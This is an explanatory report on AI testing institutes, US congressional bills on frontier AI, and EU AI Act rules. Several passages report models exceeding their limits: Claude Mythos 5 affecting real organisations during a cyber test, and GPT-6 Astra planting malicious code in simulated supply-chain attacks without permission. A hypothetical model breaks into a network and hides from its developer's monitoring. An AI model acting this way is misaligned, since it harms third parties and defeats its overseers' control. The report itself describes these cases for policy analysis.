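Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute CAISI in June 2025. He complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and said CAISI would help American companies innovate. It would still test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers under voluntary agreements, and would now also assess foreign AI systems.

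CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI could test the models without an agreement with DeepSeek because the weights were already public, but that also made the test too late to affect the release. In July 2026 CAISI and AISI jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that its cyber capabilities trailed those of the leading closed American models.

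Tests of closed models can give some warning of what open models will be able to do later. AISI estimated in 2026 that recent open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautions elsewhere that this does not predict whether open models will match the larger jumps that closed models made starting in spring 2026.

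### The international network

Several other governments set up their own institutes, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its first members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Many of the institutes had small teams and no agreements with frontier developers, so they had more to gain from sharing methods than the British and American institutes did.

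The members have run joint exercises in which several institutes use the same tests and compare their results. In the first, for the San Francisco meeting, they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in set-up could easily change a score. The second covered two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. Testers used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on subjects such as privacy and violent crime. They found that a model's safeguards could work better in one language than in another, which a government relying on English-language results could easily miss.

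In the third exercise, in July 2025, the members tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, and Britain led on cybersecurity. The members focused on how to test the models rather than ranking them, since they were still learning how to test agents reliably. These exercises have mostly used models that were already available, so they have done more to improve testing than to inform release decisions.

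By February 2026 the group had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name leaves out "safety", a word the British and American institutes had already dropped from their own names. The name also describes a narrower purpose, the science of measuring what AI systems do, which governments can share even when they disagree about regulation. The network published points of consensus and open questions before the AI summit in India that month, and met again in Seoul in July to work on best practice. AISI has also made separate arrangements with countries including Canada, Australia and Germany.

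### When a test affected real people

Testing can itself cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off, and AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as it usually did at the time. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

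AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August 2026. It no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests, and in October it described other security changes and the work that remained. Because AISI asks companies for their most dangerous models with the safeguards off, it has to contain them at least as well as the companies do. It failed to do so in this case, though several developers had similar failures in their own tests that year.

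In September AISI published a study of the same sort of behaviour, using simulations rather than real targets. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model created fake identities and put malicious code into imitation open-source projects without permission. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will install. AISI saw this behaviour more often in GPT-6 Astra than in earlier OpenAI models. The 29.2% rate cannot be compared directly with Mythos 5's rate of about 21% (nine of 43 runs), because the two models faced different tests. It also does not show how often GPT-6 Astra would do this in ordinary use.

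### The dispute over British access

At the start of September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), although METR had tested it before release. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) and *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) both noted on 9 September that this was the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model. The company's announcement said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that Anthropic was working with the US government to extend access in the US and abroad.

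On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which also handles the lists of trusted partners. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic appeared to have complied. It declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

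A senior American official gave Politico two reasons for asking OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back models from British testers: the developers were "American companies", and the administration wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reports the security reason. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reports that President Trump had objected more broadly, saying that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models.

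The security argument has some merit, because a government with early access can repair its own networks first, as trusted partners do. But AISI is a close ally's testing body, and if it works through an API, it never has the weights. The official also said that reviewing models first had been American policy "with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's earlier access to Anthropic's models, unless the Americans always finished testing early enough for AISI to run its own tests before launch.

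Narayan (2026) gives the clearest account of why Britain wants early access in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech from 12 October. He recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and that Parliament created an inspectorate in 1833 with just four inspectors. He argued that governments likewise need institutions with the expertise to understand AI. Testing before release also gives testers a chance to get weaknesses fixed before attackers can use them against British hospitals or banks. But unlike the factory inspectors, who had a legal right to enter mills, AISI needs an invitation from the developer and sometimes, as in September, the consent of the American government.

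The White House had dropped its request by the day before the speech. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, cites an 11 October Daily Telegraph report that American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Reuters saw this as a softer American stance on international safety work. It came two days after Trump's task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment.

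*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) gives more of the Telegraph's account. It credits private lobbying by Narayan and says the restored access covered Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Butcher writes that the White House had "ordered" the companies to stop sharing models, but Politico and Reuters both describe a request. After the June export controls, however, Anthropic had good reason to comply with even a request.

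Neither Reuters nor Butcher explains why Washington changed its mind, beyond the reported lobbying. AISI was testing an unreleased OpenAI model within about a month, which is the best evidence that access returned.

### The Zero Energy test

That model was GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested from 10 to 13 November on a cyber range called Zero Energy. A cyber range is a simulated computer network where testers can practise attacks without harming anyone. This one imitated the network of a fictional company with valuable commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

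AISI's earlier ranges each contained a weak path that a model could find. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these, The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations, which AISI took as a sign that the gains were not limited to one model family. Zero Energy had stronger protection and no planted weakness. The technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), says the aim was to find out whether a model could discover and use a way in by itself.

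| Model | Runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took GPT-6.2 Astra 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve of its runs only about one time in 20. The twelve successes in twelve runs are therefore strong evidence about performance on this network, but weaker evidence about networks in general, since AISI tested only one of this kind.

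The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them, and nobody was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points to a mistake in the set-up that gave the model a head start. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models' new behaviour suggested that they could do more than the test had shown. That is a reasonable view of the models' skill, but alert defenders at a real company might still have stopped them.

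GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in the summer, failed every attempt. That comparison is more informative than any single success rate. Narayan said the government had not expected any model to solve Zero Energy until 2027. According to IT Pro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months. A range that takes five months to build may now be out of date by the time testers first use it.

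The result did not change OpenAI's risk rating. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the highest category in its own safety framework, when it unveiled the model on 3 September. Mathrubhumi, an Indian newspaper, reports that the company delayed public access and introduced new containment measures. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating at its launch in mid-November. AISI said its results supported both ratings. This was useful because a company might otherwise be suspected of overstating its model's power for publicity, or understating it to avoid delay.

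AISI published its findings on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. It had no power to delay the release, require stronger safeguards or make OpenAI prove the existing ones worked. The NCSC could only urge organisations to reassess their own defences.

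## The bills and options debated in Congress

The institutes that test models could delay a release only if a law gave them that power, and Congress is the legislature best placed to pass one because most frontier developers are American. The House and Senate must pass the same text, most bills need the support of 60 of the 100 senators to reach a final vote, and any bill not passed by the end of a two-year Congress has to start again. The present Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027, had passed no law on frontier AI by early December 2026.

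Members of Congress have made many proposals for regulating frontier AI developers. Some would require developers to get a licence or submit to tests. Others would make them publish their safety plans or pay for harm their models cause. For nearly every proposal, Congress also has to decide whether federal law should override the laws that states have passed during the debate.

### A licensing agency

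Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing scheme for AI developers in September 2023, four months after Sam Altman recommended the idea at their hearing. Their framework, published by Blumenthal's office, would require developers to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, they would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and state attorneys general might share enforcement.

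The senators gave GPT-4 as an example of a model their scheme would cover, so OpenAI would have needed a licence for a product it was already selling. Altman, however, had meant licences for later, more powerful systems.

Supporters of licensing want regulators to check AI models before the public uses them, as they do with medicines and aircraft. The case is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them after release. But drug regulators have agreed-upon methods for running trials, whereas AI tests can seldom show that a model is safe. A licensing agency might therefore have to refuse nearly every model or approve models it did not understand. Licensing also gives an administration power over which companies may sell their models, and the export controls on Anthropic in June 2026 made it easier to imagine how such a power could be misused.

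Congress never voted on the framework. In December 2024 a group of senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, but that Congress ended two weeks later. By then, interest had moved towards lighter rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on having developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, revived the idea of licensing when he introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

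### Compulsory testing

A government can require tests without first deciding what counts as a pass. The four senators who had hosted the AI Insight Forums left this option open in their May 2024 roadmap. They asked Senate committees to work out when the law should require an evaluation before deployment. They also called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence.

Hawley and Blumenthal went further in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Developers would have to join a federal evaluation programme before their advanced models could enter interstate or foreign commerce, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The Department of Energy, which oversees the national nuclear laboratories, would run the programme, and a company that stayed out would face fines of at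 least $1 million a day. The department would then send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. Under the text published by the U.S. Senate, the plan must recommend standards, certification and licensing rules based on test results about dangers such as scheming, self-replication and automated AI development.

In 2023 the same senators wanted to require licences straight away. Their newer bill gathers evidence first, which is a reasonable answer to the complaint that nobody knows what standard to set. Its weakness is that, in the meantime, a developer that took part in the programme and did badly could apparently still release its model.

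Testing also depends on having enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing one blueprint for frontier regulation, warned that the effectiveness of compulsory testing depends on how well CAISI, the American AI institute, can keep up with every release. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that Obernolte and Trahan, two House members whose bills are described below, proposed authorising $100 million a year for CAISI. Authorisation would only permit the spending, and a later budget would still have to provide the money.

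Solender (2026) wrote in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 to hold a vote on their AI bill. Neither chamber had passed it by December.

### Published safety plans and independent audits

Disclosure laws require a developer to publish its plan for managing serious risks and to follow it. An early proposal was the Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024), sponsored by John Thune, a Republican who later became majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. It would have required transparency reports on AI used for high-impact decisions. A committee sent the bill to the full Senate in December 2024, too late for it to pass.

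The most detailed version comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On 4 June 2026 they released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which also covered education, jobs, fraud and cybersecurity. On 23 July they introduced one part separately as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The bill had five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

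The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), separates two kinds of check:

- An annual audit asks whether a large developer has followed its own published framework.
- An assessment asks whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. Only "very large" developers need one.

A company could pass the audit by following a weak plan, so the assessment matters more. Under the assessment, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A developer that expects its model to cure diseases could therefore justify more risk than one selling a model for writing advertisements, and someone has to judge whether such expectations are realistic.

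Private "independent verification organisations" with a federal licence would do that job. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its testing methods for approval. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified later turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This gives verifiers a reason to report problems. In endorsements collected by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI governance group, argues that competing verifiers can keep up with the technology better than fixed rules can.

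Competition could also work against safety if developers choose the least demanding verifier. Verifiers would also have few customers. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that with roughly five frontier labs, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private profession. The FRONTIER Act bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, but lets the developer pay for the audit.

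### Liability

Liability rules let people harmed by an AI system sue its developer for compensation. Courts judge harm after it happens, so no agency has to predict what a model will do. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to use safety knowledge that it would not share with a regulator. Hawley, who had preferred lawsuits to a new agency at the 2023 hearing, proposed the AI LEAD Act with Senator Dick Durbin in September 2025. The bill would let people sue over defective AI systems much as they can over other defective products.

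The SAFE AI Act draft of 2026 would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under ordinary negligence law, a company's liability depends on whether it took reasonable care. That standard is hard to apply when an AI agent does something nobody told it to do, as when models broke into outside systems during tests in 2026. The developer can say that it could not have foreseen the behaviour, and the victim may lack the technical records to prove otherwise.

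Lawsuits work badly for the largest disasters. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Even a company of that size could not pay for a severe pandemic, and a smaller developer might go bankrupt before its victims received anything. The Institute for Security and Technology complains that the blueprint it reviewed states liability as a single principle, although the other duties would have few consequences without a workable legal standard.

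In September 2026, Senate negotiators were considering a "duty of care" for AI companies, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Congress had passed none of these liability proposals by December.

### Preemption of state law

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Its supporters argue that a developer trains a model once and sells it in every state, so 50 sets of rules would be wasteful and the strictest state would in effect set the rules for the whole country. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas has warned of a chaotic patchwork of state laws, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Opponents reply that only the states have passed laws on frontier AI, and that overriding them before Congress agrees on a replacement would leave developers with hardly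 any rules.

In December 2024, the bipartisan House task force on AI published a report with 89 recommendations. The report favoured adding rules gradually and treated preemption as a possible tool that needed further study. Obernolte co-chaired the task force with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat.

In May 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws. The Senate version tied a similar ban to federal broadband money. According to Biometric Update, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called a ten-year ban "too blunt" and asked Congress to require disclosure from developers. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis against.

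Opposition to preemption was weaker than the lopsided vote suggests. Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn collapsed. Many senators were rejecting a moratorium that set no federal standard to replace the state laws, and some of them would support a different version.

California enacted SB 53 that September. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. Attempts to add preemption to the annual defence bill failed in the autumn. Congress did use that bill to pass provisions on how the armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

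President Trump then acted without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on that list could lose some broadband funding. The order also called for a draft federal law that would override conflicting state rules except in some areas, including child safety. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the administration had to rely on lawsuits, financial pressure and Congress. Later that month, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a frontier AI law similar to California's.

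The June 2026 draft proposed a narrower form of preemption that would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* finds that general laws and rules on deployed products, such as companion chatbots, would survive. Some critics therefore overstated the clause's scope, as in the Tech Times headline *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The clause could still have displaced three state laws on frontier AI.

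Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought the harm from its preemption outweighed the good in the rest. In a Roll Call report syndicated by ArcaMax, Brendan Steinhauser of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

Fears of a patchwork of state laws were somewhat overstated for frontier models in mid-2026, since New York had just copied much of California's wording. They may become more realistic because, according to Hashim and colleagues, California lawmakers proposed in November emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. These measures would go well beyond New York's law.

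### The 2026 bills compared

Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act in November. Obernolte was still discussing it with her but had not formally signed on. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft in early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared these two bills with the MONITOR Act on 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could organise evaluations and block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

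The table adds the June draft (U.S. House of Representatives, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). A dash marks a point that Hashim and colleagues' comparison does not settle.

| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July text and November revision) | MONITOR Act (December) | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations | July: more than 10^26 training operations | Advanced models | Frontier models |
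| Who evaluates | Licensed private verifiers; federal testing is voluntary | Licensed private verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Can the government block a release? | No section on approving models | Revision: yes, if the model is dangerous | Yes, no release without approval | Yes, and it can issue emergency orders |
| Liability | No separate section | – | – | Developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties |
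| State law | Overrides laws on model development for three years | July: uniform national standards; revision: a federal minimum | Stronger state laws survive | A federal minimum |
| Start, counted from enactment | CAISI set up within 60 days | July: main rules within 180 days, frameworks and audits within a year | – | Emergency orders almost at once, most duties after 18 months |

The June and July texts use the same compute threshold but define the companies they cover differently. In June, a "large" developer had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. In July, it needed more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, both over three years. A "very large" developer needed more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. Because a company must meet both tests, a start-up could spend $5 billion of its investors' money on a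 powerful model and avoid the large developer's duties if its revenue did not exceed $50 million.

The July bill would also let officials raise its compute and money thresholds but not lower them. This protects smaller companies as training budgets grow. But better training methods could produce a dangerous model that falls below the thresholds, and officials could not lower them to cover it.

SAFE AI would intervene earliest, with evaluators testing models before a company used them internally as well as before it sold them. Models would have to meet government safety standards. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let the agency ban fully automated AI research. The revised FRONTIER Act adds self-improving AI to its list of catastrophic risks but sets no binding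 federal safety standards.

Embedded officials would see more than visiting auditors do, but after years in the same offices they might become too friendly with the company. Schiff had praised the idea of independent monitors within AI companies in the September 2026 essay *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, but his bill relies on outside verifiers and a final government decision.

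Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. The draft would also preempt some state laws.

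A narrow trigger protects companies from arbitrary orders, and Anthropic had recently received an order that many observers considered arbitrary. But evaluators may find that a model can help make a weapon without knowing of anyone who plans to use the model that way, and it is doubtful whether that risk is "imminent". Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. An Anthropic spokesperson called the company's proposals "sensible policies" that it had advocated since June.

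### One invented model under each bill

Suppose a company called Marsh Labs trains a model called Heron with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. By the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, that takes 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the American threshold. Marsh then uses another 3 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful answers. Under both House texts, this later training counts toward the total, so Heron reaches 1.2 × 10^26 operations and is a frontier model.

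Over three years, Marsh earned $1.4 billion, including $900 million last year, and spent $6 billion on AI. It is a large developer under both texts, but not a very large one under the FRONTIER Act. Two months after release, a customer's Heron agent breaks into a hospital supplier's network without being told to and hides what it did from Marsh's monitoring system.

Under the **Great American AI Act**, Marsh would publish a safety framework before release. A licensed verifier would check whether the company follows the framework and whether its safeguards are adequate. Tech Times reports that these audits would happen twice a year. Marsh would not have to wait for federal approval. The break-in would probably count as a "critical safety incident", since the draft's definition includes loss of control and the failure of safeguards. California could not enforce its law on model development for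 the first three years.

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, Marsh's framework must explain how the company decides whether to use Heron internally and whether to deploy it. An outside auditor checks compliance once a year, but Marsh doesn't need the deeper assessment required of very large developers. Publishing Heron's weights would count as a substantial change and require a new review of catastrophic risk. After the break-in, Marsh reports to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who receives incident reports according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Loss of control is enough to trigger a report. Hiding from the monitors would count separately only if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

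Under the November revision of the FRONTIER Act, the government could block Heron if it judged the model dangerous, and California's stronger rules would still apply. Evidence that Heron could improve itself would fall under the new category of catastrophic risk.

Under the **MONITOR Act**, an independent organisation would evaluate Heron, and Marsh could not release it until the government approved. The break-in would give officials a reason to block the model, and Marsh would still have to follow any stronger state rules.

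Under the **SAFE AI Act**, government evaluators working at Marsh would test Heron before the company's own engineers used it. If Heron failed to meet federal standards, the Commerce Secretary could block its release. Marsh would have to report the break-in, and the hospital supplier could seek compensation from Marsh even though nobody there intended the attack. Officials could order Marsh to stop offering Heron if it posed a serious and immediate danger. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also includes civil penalties for violations.

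Suppose Marsh uses 10^24 operations to train a small student model on Heron's answers. Neither House text would treat the student as a frontier model, even if it had learned the skills that Heron used in the attack.

Timing could matter more than any of these differences. If SAFE AI became law on 1 March 2027, most of its duties would begin around 1 September 2028. The July FRONTIER Act would require frameworks and first audits by 1 March 2028. A Heron released in autumn 2027 would come out before both deadlines, and under SAFE AI only an emergency order could stop it. If developers kept releasing models at the 2026 pace, several generations could come out during SAFE AI's 18-month wait.

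### Why nothing had passed by December 2026

Preemption of state laws is the best-documented obstacle to a federal AI law. It defeated the moratorium in 2025 and divided opinion on the June draft, which House Democrats rejected within hours of its release, according to Tech Times. Companies that want one national rule have little reason to support a federal law if states can still add to it. Many Democrats and safety groups will not give up state laws for weaker federal ones. The Senate draft that Stan described in September would also have overridden state laws.

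None of the three bills on the table in December would preempt state laws, so preemption cannot explain why they had not advanced. They also had little Republican support. SAFE AI was the only bipartisan bill, with Maloy as its single Republican sponsor, and Trahan's revision had lost Obernolte's formal backing. A bill that keeps stronger state laws may satisfy most Democrats but still fall far short of 60 votes in the Senate.

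These bills were also new. Schiff introduced his a month before the end of the Congress, and the SAFE AI sponsors were still asking for comments on theirs. Older proposals had stalled too. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September. House leaders choose which bills the chamber debates, so a bill that clears committee is unlikely to advance without their support.

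In the Senate, negotiations took longer than their supporters had hoped. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. A month later, a reported bill from Thune and Klobuchar still appeared to be far from a deal (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*), even though Thune, as majority leader, largely controls the Senate's timetable.

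November's elections gave Democrats a reason to wait, because they will control Congress from January and can expect better terms then. Trump could still veto a bill he disliked. Hashim and Irwin reported that before the vote, some feared Republicans would rush through their own bill before the new Congress met.

Companies' money is a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is weaker. People and companies in the industry fund political groups on both sides of the regulation debate. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that the June draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour, so industry lobbying alone cannot explain its failure. No public record shows how many votes lobbying changed.

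Congress can pass laws about AI when the harm is specific and the remedy is narrow. In May 2025, Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them. As of December 2025, it was the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025). Victims had told Congress about their experiences, and the act did not need a new agency or a theory of catastrophic risk.

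A similarly narrow measure on frontier AI might have the best chance of passing. In July 2026 Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). In October Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". Such a switch would not work on stolen weights or on open models that people have already downloaded.

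## Rules for developers in the European Union and the Asia-Pacific

American developers already had binding duties in Europe while Congress debated. The EU AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company trained it. The duties for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026.

### What the AI Act requires

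Under the EU AI Act, a provider is a company that puts a model on the market under its own name. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model for regulators, give businesses that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless their models pose systemic risk.

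The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the hardware it runs on. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the main dangers as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

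The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this. For example, it requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity without defining it. Legislators added general-purpose models late in the negotiations, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that this left the provisions underspecified. The EU code of practice was meant to fill in the details.

Later amendments have not moved the dates for general-purpose models. The AI Omnibus, a package of changes the Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed the separate rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. During the negotiations, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted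 that the delay would not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models. The original Act already gave general-purpose models on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply.

### Drafting the code of practice

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, organised the drafting but did not write the text. It chose 13 independent experts to lead four working groups, one of which dealt with transparency and copyright. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the other three dealt with identifying systemic risk, reducing it by technical means, and managing it inside a company.

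Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening online meeting on 30 September 2024, including developers, businesses that use their models, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. In each round, the experts published a draft, took written comments for two to four weeks, discussed the draft with the working groups and revised it.

Developers also had private workshops with the chairs in every round. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* justifies this by calling developers the code's "main addressees". The Act gives providers the leading role and other groups a supporting one.

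*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, reports that the other participants could not speak freely or use a chat in the large meetings. They submitted questions beforehand and voted on which ones the chairs should answer, and they could respond to speakers only with emojis. Civil society groups had one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and one participant recalled officials telling them that only minor changes were still possible. Google, however, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered the developers.

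Google was right about the numbers, but a majority matters less to a company that meets the chairs separately. Corporate Europe Observatory's account is not neutral, because the group campaigns against business lobbying, and it relies partly on anonymous insiders. However, the Commission's own description confirms the most important point, that only developers had workshops throughout the process.

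Pressure on the Commission grew towards the end of drafting. Euronews (2025) reported in April that the US government's mission to the EU had written to the Commission to object to the code. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the text neared completion. The code was due by 2 May 2025 but came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began.

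### How the text changed

| Draft | Systemic risks | Copyright |
|---|---|---|
| First, 14 November 2024 | Six, including large-scale discrimination | Measures for both training data and later use of the model |
| Second, 19 December 2024 | A compulsory list and a weaker list of "additional risks for consideration" | "Due diligence" on datasets obtained from others |
| Third, 11 March 2025 | Discrimination moves to the weaker list | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain information about those datasets |
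| Final, 10 July 2025 | Four named risks, and a duty to look for others | Firm commitments, mostly about data collected by web crawlers |

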